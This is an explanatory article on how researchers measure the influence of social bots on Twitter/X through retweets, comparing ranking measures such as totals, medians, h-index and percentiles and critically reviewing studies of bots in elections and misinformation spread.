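# Measuring the influence of social bots by retweets: reach, rank and the limits of the evidence

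## What a retweet records and what influence means

A social bot is a social media account that is run wholly or partly by software and presents itself as an ordinary user. Such bots became a public worry around the 2016 US presidential election. *#DEBATENIGHT* (Rizoiu, Graham and colleagues, 2018), a study of Twitter during the first televised debate between the candidates, described fears that bots had infiltrated political discussion and manipulated opinion on a large scale. Most of the evidence on social bots comes from Twitter, which was renamed X in 2023. Researchers, platforms and journalists who want to know whether a bot mattered often look first at its retweets, the times other accounts passed its posts on to their own followers.

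Suppose a researcher finds an account that looks automated, and one of its posts about an election has five retweets. The researcher can't tell from that count whether the post influenced anyone. Five other bots may have retweeted it without any human seeing it, or a few thousand people may have read it and some may have changed their minds, though only five retweeted it.

### Posts, retweets, quotes and replies

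On X, an account can write an original post, reply to a post, quote a post (share it with a comment) or retweet it (share it unchanged). X now calls a retweet a "repost", but most of the research still uses the older word. According to X's *Glossary*, reposts "always retain original attribution", so the retweeter's followers see the post under its author's name.

*Just Another Day on Twitter* (2023) covers all posts from one full day in September 2022. Retweets made up 50.7% of them, replies 24.2%, original posts 20.8% and quotes 4.3%.

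According to X's help page *About different types of posts*, an original post goes to the author's followers, while a reply goes mainly to people who follow both the person replying and the person they are answering. X also adds posts from accounts a user doesn't follow to their timeline, chosen partly by how popular the posts are and how people in the user's network have reacted to them. A retweet therefore sends the post to the retweeter's followers and may also lead X's software to show it to people who follow neither account.

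A user can also undo a retweet, as X's *How to Repost* explains, and then retweet the same post again. In *Attentional DoS*, Toya, Sugano and colleagues (2026) examined 4.43 billion retweets on X, made from April 2025 to March 2026, of Japanese-language posts with at least 1,000 reactions. Only 0.20% of user-post pairs had repeat retweets. Still, the data that researchers download list retweet events, so a researcher who counts each event as a different person will count a few people many times.

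### From a post to a political effect

Several things have to happen before a bot's post has a political effect. The account posts, X shows the post to someone, and that person notices it. They may retweet it. They, or someone the post reaches later, come to believe it and act on that belief, for example by voting differently or not voting. Outsiders can observe some of these steps much more easily than others.

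| Step | What an outsider can observe |
|---|---|
| Posted | The post, its author and the time |
| Displayed | A view count, on most posts since December 2022 |
| Noticed | Nothing, unless the reader reacts |
| Retweeted | The retweet and the account that made it |
| Believed | Nothing on the platform; researchers have to ask people or run experiments |
| Acted on | Mostly events away from the platform |

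*Reach* is the number of distinct people who saw a post. A *view*, or impression, is one display of the post on a screen. One person can produce several views, so reach can be no larger than the number of views and may be much smaller. When Twitter began to publish view counts in December 2022, it counted every display, and FOX 35 Orlando's *Twitter now publicly shows view counts next to tweets* quotes the company's explanation that "Even an author looking at their own Tweet counts as a view". Twitter itself mixed the two terms when it told users that the new number would let them see the "reach" of their posts (Tubefilter, 2022).

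*Engagement* is any recorded reaction, such as a like, reply, quote or retweet, but studies differ in which reactions they include. Soufan (2026), in *The Structure of Participation and Attention in Arabic-Language Hezbollah Discourse on X*, adds up likes, retweets and replies but leaves out quotes. Toya and colleagues count the distinct accounts that reacted in any of several ways, and warn that this number is a stand-in for audience, not a measure of views. Engagement figures from different studies are therefore not comparable without checking what each one counts.

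The steps need not come in the order of the table, either. A user can retweet an article without reading it. X may prompt them to open it first, but they can go ahead anyway. A bot can retweet a post without any person noticing anything. A reader can believe a post, repeat it in conversation and vote accordingly without interacting with it on X.

Most people who read a tweet probably do not react to it. Two months after buying Twitter, Elon Musk said that over 90% of users read but do not post, reply or like, and that people read posts about 100 times more often than they like them. These are round figures from an owner who wanted the site to look more active, but independent data also suggest that most users rarely post. For *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter*, Pew Research Center followed 917 public accounts belonging to American survey respondents from June to September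 2021. The busiest quarter of these users wrote 97% of the posts, and the median user among the rest posted nothing in a month.

Pew's follower counts also give a rough idea of what five retweets could add to a post's audience. The busy users had a median of 230 followers and the others 29, so five busy users would have about 1,150 followers between them and five of the others about 145. Nobody can work out the real number of extra readers from the retweet count alone. It could be lower than these totals, because followers overlap and many don't open the app that day, or higher, because X also shows posts to strangers.

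### Why researchers count retweets

Retweets became the standard measure largely because they are public and easy to count. Anyone can look up which accounts retweeted a post, whereas X now shows a liker's name only to that liker and the post's author (*Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content*, 2026).

Rizoiu and colleagues cite two 2010 studies, by Cha and colleagues and by Kwak and colleagues, as evidence that counts of followers, retweets and mentions indicate how influential a user is. Many later rankings build on such counts.

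Political researchers also use retweets because they often read them as agreement. *Recurrent patterns of user behavior in different electoral campaigns* (2026), a study of Twitter during Spain's general elections of 2015 and 2016, states that retweeting "usually, but not always" implies endorsement. In *Relationship between ideology and language in the Catalan independence context* (2026), Atienza-Barthelemy, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues base their method on this reading. Using Twitter data from autumn 2017, they assigned fixed opinions to some prominent users for and against independence, then estimated everyone else's by repeatedly averaging the opinions of the accounts linked to them by retweets. They also called users "influential" if they had received many retweets. The lowest threshold was seven retweets over fifty days, and 352,397 accounts passed it.

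The studies that asked people what they mean by retweeting are old. The earliest, *Tweet, Tweet, Retweet* (boyd, Golder and Lotan, 2010), drew on replies to a question that one of the three posted from a personal Twitter account. It lists ten motives, among them spreading a post to new audiences, agreeing with someone in public and validating another person's thoughts. Many users at the time still retweeted by hand, copying the text and often changing it. Twitter had only just introduced a button that passes a post on intact, so part of the list describes a practice that has died out.

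For *What Do Retweets Indicate?*, Metaxas, Mustafaraj and colleagues (2015) surveyed 316 people in July 2014. Of the respondents, 94% said they retweet a message because it interests them, and about three quarters wanted it to be trustworthy or to be something they agreed with. Among journalists and bloggers, 57% thought it important to agree with a message they retweet, compared with 75% of the other respondents. The team also found 2,585 Twitter profiles with wording about retweets and endorsement or agreement, such as a statement that a retweet is not an endorsement. In a random tenth of these profiles, just over half belonged to people in the media. The team interpreted the disclaimer as a sign that its writer expects others to take a retweet as endorsement.

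That is fair, but the sample came through the researchers' own contacts, and two thirds of the participants had a university degree. More importantly, participants described their general habits, and someone who prefers to retweet posts they agree with may still sometimes retweet one because it is absurd.

Majmundar, Allem and colleagues (2018), in *The Why We Retweet scale*, found more room for such cases. In 2016 they asked 1,433 American users, all from a study of people on Twitter and their health behaviour, how often they retweeted for each of 19 reasons. They then used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups answers which rise and fall together, and arrived at four motives: to show approval, to argue, to gain attention and to entertain. The arguing motive was the shakiest of the four on their reliability tests, and some respondents probably had quotes in mind, since a plain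 retweet leaves nowhere to put the argument. Even so, two of the other motives, gaining attention and entertaining, imply no belief in the post. The same team objects to treating the most retweeted messages as the most influential, because the meaning of a retweet may change with the reason for it. (They had nonetheless picked the "opinion leaders" in their own sample by how often others retweeted them, which shows how hard the habit is to avoid.)

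These surveys are relevant to the bot's five retweets only if people made those retweets. If software made them, it was following an operator's instructions, and the motive was the operator's.

### Most posts get nothing

Five sounds like a small number. Whether it is depends on the comparison, because attention on social media is extremely unequal. *Holy Tweets* (2020), a study of posts that share verses of the Quran, has a clear example. Posts that people had written by hand received 2.78 retweets on average. Yet only 22% of them received any retweet at all, so the typical post got none, and those that got some must have averaged between twelve and thirteen. Among posts that apps had sent out automatically, just 6% received a retweet. (These apps do not pose as people, so they are not social bots in the sense used here.)

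The pattern holds well beyond religious verses. Pecile, Di Martino and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Structural Inequality of Online Interactions Across Platforms*, studied X (from 2019 to 2023), YouTube and Gab, a lightly moderated network. For each five-day window, they took the median engagement on each user's posts and measured how it varied between users. One of their tests divides the mean by the standard deviation. This ratio is 1 for an exponential distribution, in which very large values are rare, and falls towards 0 when a few huge values inflate the standard deviation. For engagement received, it was almost always close to 0, and on most platforms it stayed there over time, so the mean does not represent a typical user.

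More recent figures show a similar concentration among accounts. In Soufan's data on Arabic-language discussion of Hezbollah, from the first eight days of March 2026, 8,148 accounts received a total of 519,462 likes, retweets and replies, or about 64 each on average. The top 1% (81 accounts) received 61.5% of the total and the top tenth received 96.2%, while the other nine tenths averaged fewer than three reactions each. X's search function returned only some of the matching posts, so the exact shares are uncertain, but only a very unrepresentative sample could account for a gap this large.

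A bot that gets five retweets on one post has done well. In Pew Research Center's data from 2021, the busiest quarter of American Twitter users typically received one retweet a month across all their posts, so the bot's post received as many as such a user would in five months. The bot would rank well above most accounts, but its post might still have had few readers.

### Active, seen, influential

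Much of the confusion about bots comes from treating three claims as one. The first is that an account posted a lot, the second is that its posts appeared on people's screens, and the third is that somebody thought or acted differently because of it.

Activity is easy to measure, since anyone with the data can count posts, but it is a poor guide to the rest. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) studies Moltbook, a social network whose users are all AI agents, and uses the Gini index to compare inequality in posting and in upvotes. The index runs from 0, when every agent has the same amount, to 1, when one agent has everything. It was 0.60 for posts written and 0.99 for upvotes received, so many agents posted often but got few or no upvotes.

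To show that people saw an account's posts, a researcher needs view counts or, better, reach. Retweets help somewhat, because a person who retweets a post has normally had it on a screen, but they give only a low minimum estimate of the audience, and no minimum if the retweeters are bots. To show that the posts changed people, a researcher needs to compare those who saw them with similar people who never did, or with the same people beforehand. Studies of political attitudes try to make such comparisons.

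"Influence" can refer to the spread of a user's posts or to their effect on what people think. Rizoiu and colleagues found that bots were 2.5 times more influential than humans during the 2016 debate, defining a user's influence as the user's estimated contribution to the spread of retweets, averaged over the user's posts. A newspaper reader told that bots were "2.5 times more influential" would very likely take this to be about voters, but the study did not measure whether bots changed what anyone watching the debate thought.

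## Counting and ranking the retweets an account receives

The debate study's figure of 2.5 is a ratio of averages. Rizoiu and colleagues averaged the estimated influence of each user's posts, then averaged those results separately for bots and humans. The ratio could have been much larger or smaller if they had compared totals or medians. Anyone who ranks accounts has to make a similar choice, because an account's posts receive different numbers of retweets, and these must be reduced to one number to rank the account.

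Three invented accounts show how much the choice of measure matters. Account A has written 1,000 posts, each retweeted once, and each time by a different account. Account B has written 10 posts, of which one has 500 retweets and the other nine have none. Account C has written 50 posts, each with 20 retweets from the same 20 accounts.

### One number per account

Take an account with *n* original posts that received *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on up to *r*ₙ retweets. The simplest measure is the total:

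$$T = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_n$$

Accounts A and C tie at 1,000 retweets, and B has 500. DeVerna, Aiyappa and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and characterizing superspreaders of low-credibility content on Twitter*, call this total "Influence" but count only retweets of posts that link to untrustworthy news sources.

An account can raise its total just by posting more, so many researchers divide the total by the number of posts to get the mean, *T*/*n*. B has the highest mean, 50, but only because of one post. C has a mean of 20 and A has a mean of 1. The median is the middle value when the posts are ordered by retweets. C has the highest median, 20, followed by A with 1 and B with 0.

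Real bots show the same gap between mean and median. In the debate data, the mean number of followers was ten times as high for bots as for humans because a few bots had very large followings. The median bot had 190 followers, compared with 253 for the median human.

An account's average retweets per post depends on which posts are counted. Khan and Michalas (2021), in *Seeing and Believing*, scored the accounts of 50,000 politicians and divided retweets by everything an account had posted, including its retweets of other people. An account that mostly retweets others therefore gets a low ratio even if its own posts are retweeted often. Kramer, Greve and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Superspreaders*, a study of conspiracy theories about COVID-19, identified posts from their retweets, so a post that nobody retweeted never entered the data. In such a dataset, B would have one post instead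 of ten, and its mean and median would both be 500.

None of these measures takes any notice of who did the retweeting. For that, a researcher needs the number of distinct retweeters:

$$D = |R_1 \cup R_2 \cup \dots \cup R_n|$$

*R*₁ is the set of accounts that retweeted the first post, and so on, and *D* counts each account once however many posts it retweeted. A has 1,000 distinct retweeters, B has 500 and C has 20. Kramer and colleagues compared 27 ways of ranking accounts, and none of them counts distinct retweeters. One reason is probably that the number of retweets appears on the post itself, while calculating *D* requires the identity of every retweeter.

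The h-index comes from the study of scientists' careers. A scientist has an h-index of 10 if 10 of their papers have at least 10 citations each, and they don't have 11 papers with at least 11. For retweets:

$$h = \max\{k : \text{at least } k \text{ posts have at least } k \text{ retweets each}\}$$

You can find an account's h-index by sorting its posts from most retweets to fewest and going down the list until a post has fewer retweets than its position. The h-index is the position just before that one. (The procedure printed in Khan and Michalas returns the later position, which is one too high.) C's twentieth and twenty-first posts have 20 retweets each, so C has an h-index of 20. A and B each have an h-index of 1 because their second posts have fewer than two retweets. A single viral post can't raise a user's h-index above 1, which DeVerna and colleagues like because they want to find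 accounts that succeed repeatedly.

C has by far the highest h-index, although only 20 accounts have ever retweeted it. An account can normally have only one active retweet of a given post at a time, so the h-index can't be higher than the number of distinct retweeters. An h-index of 20 therefore requires at least 20 retweeters, but it doesn't show that there are more. Twenty cooperating accounts can produce it by all retweeting the same 20 posts, and C's other 30 posts don't raise its h-index.

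Kramer and colleagues also tested two variants of the h-index. Their M-index divides *h* by the number of months since the account's first post in the data, so C would score 20 after one month and 2 after ten. The g-index is the largest number *g* for which the account's top *g* posts have at least *g*² retweets between them, which gives more credit for very successful posts. C gets 20, B gets 10 and A gets 1. B stops at 10 only because it has no more posts. Some versions of the g-index add imaginary posts with no retweets to the list, which raises B to 22 (22² is 484, just under B's total of 500) and puts it ahead of C.

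| Measure | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total retweets | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 | A and C, then B |
| Mean per post | 1 | 50 | 20 | B, C, A |
| Median per post | 1 | 0 | 20 | C, A, B |
| Distinct retweeters | 1,000 | 500 | 20 | A, B, C |
| h-index | 1 | 1 | 20 | C, then A and B |
| g-index | 1 | 10 | 20 | C, B, A |

Each of the three accounts comes first on at least one row and last on at least one other. Scores that mix several measures are even harder to interpret. Khan and Michalas average the retweet h-index with an h-index for likes and three other components. One of these three is the share of an account's tweets that are not negative in tone, so a politician can get a higher influence score by tweeting less negatively.

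### From a count to a rank

A count on its own is hard to judge, and a rank supplies a comparison. The usual form is a percentile, which places an account by how many others it beats:

$$\text{percentile} = 100 \times \frac{L + E/2}{N}$$

*N* is the number of accounts in the ranking, *L* is the number with a lower count, and *E* is the number with the same count, including the account itself. Halving *E* gives tied accounts the average of the places they share.

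Suppose A, B and C are in a group of 1,000 accounts where 900 received no retweets and the other 97 received between 1 and 400. An account with no retweets is at the 45th percentile. If only one account has exactly one retweet, it is at the 90th. B, with 500 retweets, is at 99.75, and A and C, with 1,000 each, are at 99.9. The first retweet therefore raises an account by 45 percentile points, while the 500 retweets that separate B from A add 0.15.

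The debate data were similarly skewed. Rizoiu and colleagues report that 55% of users only retweeted and wrote no original post in the data. Of the users who did write one, 72.3% received no retweets. That leaves about 12.5% of the 1.45 million users with any retweets, so a bot with one retweet outranked roughly seven users in eight. One account with two followers posted a single tweet and received 18 retweets during one of the most watched political events of the year. This put it in the top 1% of the study's influence ranking, which uses an estimate of how posts spread instead of a plain count.

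Ranks also don't show how far apart the accounts are. For the Hezbollah data from March 2026, Soufan gives the shares of engagement that went to the top 1%, 5% and 10% of accounts. These shares work out to an average of about 3,900 likes, retweets and replies for each of the 81 accounts in the top 1%, about 460 for each account in the next 4%, and about 70 for each in the next 5%. An account that falls from the 99th percentile to the 94th has lost more than nine tenths of its engagement.

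Many studies of bots report how many of the top places bots occupy. For the top *k* accounts (say, the top 100, or the top 1%), the share is

$$S_k = \frac{\text{number of bots among the top } k}{k}$$

The share of bots among the most retweeted accounts needs to be compared with their share of all the accounts in the ranking. Soufan makes this comparison for media accounts, which made up 10.4% of users but 29.6% of the top 1%, nearly three times as much.

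The share of bots among the top accounts also depends on how the accounts are ranked. In *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*, Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2018) found that likely bots made up 6% of a random sample of accounts sharing low-credibility articles, but 33% of the most active ones. They ranked accounts by how much they posted, not by how often they were retweeted. Because bots post a lot, the 33% doesn't show that bots were a third of the most influential accounts.

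An account's rank also depends on which accounts are included. Rizoiu and colleagues collected tweets with at least one of eight hashtags, such as #DebateNight and #Trump2016, from 8.45pm to 10.45pm on the night of the debate. A user who discussed the debate without any of these hashtags isn't in the data, and neither is a retweet from the following morning. Kramer and colleagues started with people who had used #coronahoax or #virushoax in early 2020, and ranked the 7,043 accounts that these people had retweeted and that had endorsed a conspiracy theory at least once. Every account in that ranking has at least one retweet, so it leaves out the many accounts with none, which lifted the debate bot above most users. In the group of 1,000 above, removing the 900 accounts without retweets moves the account with one retweet from the 90th percentile to the bottom.

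The size of a "top 1%" group depends on which accounts are counted. DeVerna and colleagues ranked 47,012 users but took the top 1% of only those with an h-index above zero, which gave them 181 accounts rather than the 470 they would have had by counting everyone. In their 10% sample of Twitter, therefore, only about 18,000 of the 47,012 users had received even one retweet for a post linking to an untrustworthy source.

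### Followers, retweets and later spread

Followers are easier to look up than retweets, so it would be convenient if the two gave the same ranking. The standard evidence that they don't is old. Cha, Haddadi and colleagues (2010), in *Measuring User Influence in Twitter*, collected nearly 55 million accounts and 1.76 billion tweets in 2009. They kept the 6.2 million users with at least ten tweets and a valid name, and ranked them by followers, by retweets and by how often others mentioned them. To compare two rankings they used Spearman's rank correlation:

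$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum (x_i - y_i)^2}{N^3 - N}$$

Here *x* and *y* are a user's places in the two rankings. If every user has the same place in both, the sum is zero and ρ is 1. If the places are unrelated, ρ is near 0.

The correlation between followers and retweets was 0.549 across all 6.2 million users, but the team thought this was mostly an artefact of ties, because many users had hardly any followers and no retweets and so were grouped together at the bottom of both rankings. The correlation was 0.122 among the top 10% of users by followers and 0.109 among the top 1%. Only two people, the actor Ashton Kutcher and the rapper Puff Daddy, appeared in all three top-20 lists, for followers, retweets and mentions. News sites and services that collect popular links got the most retweets, while celebrities got the most mentions.

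The drop in correlation from 0.549 to 0.122 probably overstates how weakly followers and retweets are related among well-known accounts. Choosing only users with many followers removes most of the variation in followers, which lowers the correlation even if the relationship is real. Retweets and mentions still had a correlation of 0.638 in the same top 10%, but the team hadn't selected users by either of those measures. Follower counts seem to help separate accounts that nobody notices from accounts that some people notice, but they are of little use for ranking the well-known ones.

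Cha and colleagues also tried dividing retweets by the number of tweets. This put local opinion leaders at the top and missed the users with the most retweets overall, so they kept using total retweets. When they ranked users by the number of tweets alone, robots ranked highest.

DeVerna and colleagues asked something more practical, which was whether a ranking made now can pick out the accounts that will spread bad information later. They took a 10% sample of all public tweets from January to October 2020 and kept the 2.4 million that linked to any of 738 sources that fact-checkers had listed as having low credibility. Using January and February only, they ranked the accounts in four ways: by followers, by total retweets, by h-index and by the score from a bot-detection tool. Then they removed accounts from the March-to-October data one at a time, starting from the top of each ranking, and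 measured how many of the retweets disappeared. An account's contribution is

$$M_i = \frac{\text{retweets of account } i\text{'s low-credibility posts}}{\text{retweets of all low-credibility posts}}$$

Removing the top ten accounts by h-index eliminated 34.6% of the retweets, and removing the top ten by total retweets eliminated 34.3%. The best possible ten, chosen with hindsight, would have eliminated 38.1%. Removing the top ten by followers eliminated almost none. Ranking by bot score worked worst, with most of the retweets remaining even after more than 2,000 of the most bot-like accounts were removed. The team concluded that bots seldom write the original posts, though they may help spread them by retweeting.

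Ranking accounts by h-index and by total retweets worked equally well for about the first 50 removals, after which the total did better. DeVerna and colleagues still preferred the h-index, because the accounts it picked out shared a larger proportion of low-credibility links (a median of 7%, compared with 3% for the accounts ranked by total retweets), so suspending them would remove less harmless material. Kramer and colleagues applied the same removal test to different data and also recommend an adapted h-index for finding human spreaders of conspiracy theories.

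The removal test shows that accounts with many retweets in the winter went on to have many in the spring and summer. The ranking and the outcome are both based on retweets, so if C's 20 loyal retweeters had carried on through October, C would have counted as a correct prediction.

### Bots compared with humans

The best-known claim that bots are retweeted as much as people comes from Bessi and Ferrara's *Social bots distort the 2016 U.S. Presidential election online discussion* (2016). They collected 20.7 million election tweets by nearly 2.8 million users from mid-September to 21 October 2016. To find bots they used BotOrNot, which scores an account by comparing over a thousand of its features with those of known bots. Limits on Twitter's data service kept them from scoring every account, so they scored the 50,000 most active, about 2% of users, who had written some 60% of the tweets. BotOrNot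 labelled 7,183 of these as likely bots. Applying that proportion to all users, they estimated that 400,000 bots, about 15% of users, had produced about 19% of the tweets.

Bessi and Ferrara found no significant difference between how much humans retweeted bots and how much they retweeted other humans. However, humans replied to other humans about ten times as much as to bots. Bessi and Ferrara inferred that bots were very effective at spreading information among people, even if they couldn't hold a conversation.

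Testing only the most active accounts may inflate the share of bots because, as Rizoiu and colleagues point out, a high volume of posts raises an account's BotOrNot score. When they scored all 1.45 million users in the debate data, they classed 17,561 as bots, or 1.2%. But they used a stricter cut-off and scored the accounts ten months after the debate, when Twitter had already suspended some. They also cite a random sample of users in the election discussion, scored with the same tool, in which just over 10% were bots. The 15% is probably too high, though perhaps not by much.

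A more serious problem is that the finding of "no difference" could come from the tool mistaking very active people for bots, which would make the two groups look alike. The comparison also doesn't account for how many posts bots and humans had each written, so it doesn't show how many retweets a typical bot post received.

Gilani, Farahbakhsh and colleagues (2017), in *An in-depth characterisation of Bots and Humans on Twitter*, measured retweets per tweet and reported that humans generally received more likes and retweets than bots. They used tweets from April 2016 on all subjects and had four students label 3,535 accounts by hand, because an inspection of BotOrNot's results had found too many errors. The tool agreed with the students' labels on only about half of the accounts. They also grouped accounts by followers, at around 1,000, 100,000, a million and over nine million, to compare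 bots and humans with similar followings. But they counted any account that consistently used automation as a bot, including those of news organisations such as CNN, so many of their bots were not social bots that pose as people. Gilani and colleagues labelled accounts more carefully, but Bessi and Ferrara studied the more relevant conversation, so neither study settles how well social bots did in 2016.

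Later work put the comparison into formulas. *Red Bots Do It Better* (2019) defines retweet pervasiveness as the share of all human retweets that go to bots' posts:

$$RTP = \frac{\text{human retweets of bot posts}}{\text{all human retweets}}$$

Its tweet success rate is the share of bots' posts that at least one human retweeted. If A, B and C were bots and all their retweeters were human, A and C would have a success rate of 100%. B would have a rate of 10%, because all 500 of its retweets were of one of its ten posts.

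Both ratios leave out retweets by other bots, which makes a visible difference. In *Down the bot hole* (2020), a year-long analysis of Twitter, 41% of all retweets were of posts by bots. That figure includes retweets by bots, which divided their own retweets evenly between posts by bots and posts by humans. This even split raised the overall figure, so the share among human retweeters must have been below 41%, though it was more than one in three. Whether this means that people found bots' posts as appealing as humans' posts depends on how many posts the bots wrote. If bots wrote a third of all posts, people who paid no attention to who was a bot would give them a third of their retweets.

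Ippa and Hashimoto (2024), in *An Analysis of Socialbots Activities and Influence in Modern Japanese Social Media*, report enough numbers to make this kind of comparison per account instead of per post. They collected Japanese tweets about former prime minister Shinzo Abe's state funeral in 2022, the April 2023 local elections, and a false story that a baking company was promoting crickets as food to get government subsidies. Using Botometer, the successor to BotOrNot, they labelled between 17% and 29% of the accounts as bots, and these accounts wrote between 30% and 37% of the tweets. They conclude that bots have more influence in Japan than they had in the 2016 US election. They base this conclusion on the bots' shares of accounts and tweets, which measure activity, and leave an index of influence to future work.

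They also report how many bots and humans received retweets. Dividing by the number of accounts of each kind (and assuming that the retweeted accounts are all among those counted) gives the chance that an account received any:

| Case | Accounts labelled as bots | Bots with any retweets | Humans with any retweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| State funeral, 2022 | 17.4% | 11.5% | 13.9% |
| Local elections, 2023 | 23.8% | 6.3% | 6.1% |
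| Baking company story, 2023 | 28.9% | 3.1% | 6.0% |

Humans did somewhat better than bots in the funeral case and about twice as well in the baking company case. Bots did better only in the local elections, but 229 of the 2,161 retweeted "bots" there were verified accounts of local governments, politicians and media organisations, which Ippa and Hashimoto think the tool misclassified. Without those 229 accounts, the bots' figure falls to 5.7%, below the humans'.

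## Posts that bots write and posts that bots pass on

The measures in the previous section count retweets of posts that an account wrote itself, but some bots write almost nothing. Suppose a fourth account, D, has no original posts and has retweeted 500 posts by other people. Its total and h-index are both 0. It has no mean because there are no posts to divide by. D comes last in any ranking by retweets received, if it appears there at all.

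D gets no credit even if people read its retweets. Suppose a woman sees a politician's post only because D retweeted it, and she retweets it too. Shao and colleagues explain that Twitter's data connect each retweet directly to the account that wrote the original. The politician's retweet count goes up by two, and D's stays at zero.

Researchers can judge a bot's influence as an author by who retweets its posts, but to judge its influence as an amplifier they have to look at what happened to the posts it retweeted. Some accounts do little except retweet. *Characterizing Retweet Bots* (2021) compares black-market retweeting accounts, most of them active between 2015 and 2017, with human users. The bots stood out for how much of their activity was retweeting, and on average they retweeted a post about a fifth sooner after it appeared than humans did.

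### Four kinds of retweet

*Detecting Bots and Assessing Their Impact in Social Networks* (Guenon des Mesnards, Hunter and colleagues, 2018) sorts retweets into four groups, according to whether the original poster and the retweeter are each labelled a bot or a human.

| Retweet | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|
| Human retweets human | One person's post reached another person, possibly through a bot that the data don't show |
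| Human retweets bot | The bot's own post reached at least one person |
| Bot retweets human | The bot's operator, or its software, picked out that post to promote |
| Bot retweets bot | Software reacted to software, perhaps under the same operator |

Only a human retweeting a bot's original post is direct evidence that the bot reached a person. A bot that retweets a human may well bring the post new readers, but the retweet alone is not evidence that it did. Bots that retweet each other to inflate their counts are a separate problem, covered later. All of this evidence also depends on labelling accounts correctly as bots or humans, and the labelling tools make many mistakes.

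### Do bots mostly write or mostly retweet?

Gilani and colleagues, whose work also appeared as the conference paper *Of bots and humans (on twitter)*, counted what their hand-labelled accounts posted in April 2016. The average bot posted 303 tweets and retweets that month, and the average human posted 192. Humans wrote 18 new tweets for every retweet, and bots wrote 13. Bots retweeted 2.2 times as much as humans, except among accounts with more than nine million followers, where humans retweeted 1.54 times as much as bots.

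Gilani and colleagues conclude that humans produce more new content and bots rely more on retweeting. That is plausible, but their ratios are strange because they imply that retweets were only 5% to 7% of these accounts' posts, whereas retweets made up half of all posts on Twitter on the full day in September 2022. The team chose accounts with at least 900 followers, which may explain part of the gap. I would not apply the exact figures to ordinary users.

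Bots don't always retweet more than humans, either. In *Measuring bot and human behavioral dynamics*, Pozzana and Ferrara (2018) studied tweets from the two weeks before the final round of the 2017 French presidential election. They used Botometer to separate bots from humans and divided each account's tweets into sessions, starting a new session after an hour without a tweet. In sessions of 20 to 25 tweets, humans had a higher share of retweets than bots throughout. The human share also rose as a session went on, while the bots' share stayed about level. People who post 20 times in one sitting are unusual, so this doesn't refute Gilani and colleagues, but it does mean that being a bot isn't enough to show that an account is an amplifier.

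### Who retweets whom

Gilani and colleagues also found that humans with very large followings received 24 times as many retweets per tweet as bots with similar followings. The ratio was two to one among accounts with around 100,000 or a million followers, and about even among those with around 1,000. The students who labelled the smaller bots noticed that these bots typically belonged to networks of accounts that promoted one another, so similar retweet counts among small accounts don't necessarily mean that bots and humans appealed equally to people.

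In the same data, bots retweeted other bots more than three times as much as they retweeted humans, and humans retweeted other humans more than twice as much as they retweeted bots. There were 1,525 bots and 2,010 humans, so accounts choosing at random would have retweeted about 1.3 humans for every bot. Both groups therefore retweeted their own kind more than they would have by chance. But the "bots" included news organisations, so the pattern may not hold for social bots.

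Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017), in *Online Human-Bot Interactions*, assigned bot scores to about 14 million active English-language accounts from late 2015 and compared them with the scores of the accounts they retweeted. Accounts scoring above 0.8, which they call simple bots, tended to retweet each other. Accounts scoring between 0.5 and 0.7, which they call more sophisticated, retweeted humans. Humans retweeted some bots but rarely mentioned them.

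The scoring itself may account for some of the tendency of bots to retweet bots. The tool takes into account the profiles of the users an account retweets, including their age and followers, so an account may score highly partly because it retweets bot-like accounts. When the team checked the tool against hand-labelled accounts, it was also only 60% to 80% accurate for scores between 0.4 and 0.8, so some of the "sophisticated" bots that retweeted humans were probably human themselves.

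Guenon des Mesnards and colleagues studied Twitter data on six political events between 2015 and 2018, including the second US presidential debate of 2016 and the leak of Emmanuel Macron's campaign emails. They labelled about 300 accounts per event by hand, 1,707 in total, and classed 147 as bots. In their map of retweets about Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory about a Washington pizzeria, both bots and humans seemed to prefer retweeting humans. But 92% of the labelled accounts in that map were humans, so even an account that retweeted at random would mostly have retweeted humans.

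The team then used BotOrNot to label nearly all the accounts and calculated this for each one:

$$\text{retweets per human target} = \frac{\text{retweets the account gave to humans}}{\text{different humans it retweeted}}$$

They did the same for bot targets. For both bots and humans, the average was higher for human targets. This average measures how often an account retweets the same target, not the share of its retweets that go to humans. An account that retweets one human ten times and 30 bots once each averages ten retweets per human target and one per bot target, but three quarters of its retweets go to bots.

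The labels are also a weak point. In the team's own tests, BotOrNot detected fewer than 20% of the bots at a setting that wrongly flagged about 5% of humans. The team admits that the labels are noisy but considers them good enough to show the pattern.

The studies disagree about bots, which favoured other bots in Gilani's sample but favoured humans in the political conversations, possibly because the bots had different purposes. Both studies found that humans favour humans, but neither suggests that humans ignored bots altogether. It is the humans' behaviour that matters for judging whether a bot reached people.

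### Bots that share an article early

The best-known evidence for amplification comes from Shao and colleagues. Between May 2016 and March 2017 they collected 13.6 million tweets linking to 389,569 articles from 120 websites that journalists and fact-checkers had listed as unreliable. In their random sample of accounts, the 6% they labelled as bots posted 31% of the tweets with such links.

To see when bots took part, the researchers timed shares of the 1,000 most widely shared articles from the moment each first appeared on Twitter, and scored a sample of 60,000 accounts that had shared them. Bots were especially common in the first few seconds. People did most of the retweeting, and they retweeted bots' posts about as much as other people's. Across articles, human tweets rose faster than bot tweets, which the researchers took as a sign that bots had set off human sharing. For articles from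 fact-checking websites, the two rose in proportion.

Shao and colleagues conjecture that early bots help an article go viral. Their data can't confirm this, because they looked at early sharing only for articles that did go viral. Bots may have been just as quick to share thousands of articles that never spread. For example, a website can set up an account that tweets a link to each new article as soon as it goes online. Such an account would always be among the first to share an article, whether or not it went viral.

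The comparison of human and bot tweets has a similar weakness. Suppose one article has 10 bot tweets and 20 human tweets, and another has 100 and 400. The second has ten times as many bot tweets and twenty times as many human tweets. Bots may have drawn people in, or people may have liked the second article more while the bots couldn't keep pace. Shao and colleagues mention that the bots' share of tweets "gets diluted" as articles become more popular, and in this example it falls from a third to a fifth.

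The fact-checking articles are a partial answer, since they also vary in popularity but don't show the pattern. However, only 4 of the 598 tweets linking to fact-checks in the random sample came from likely bots, so there is little to compare.

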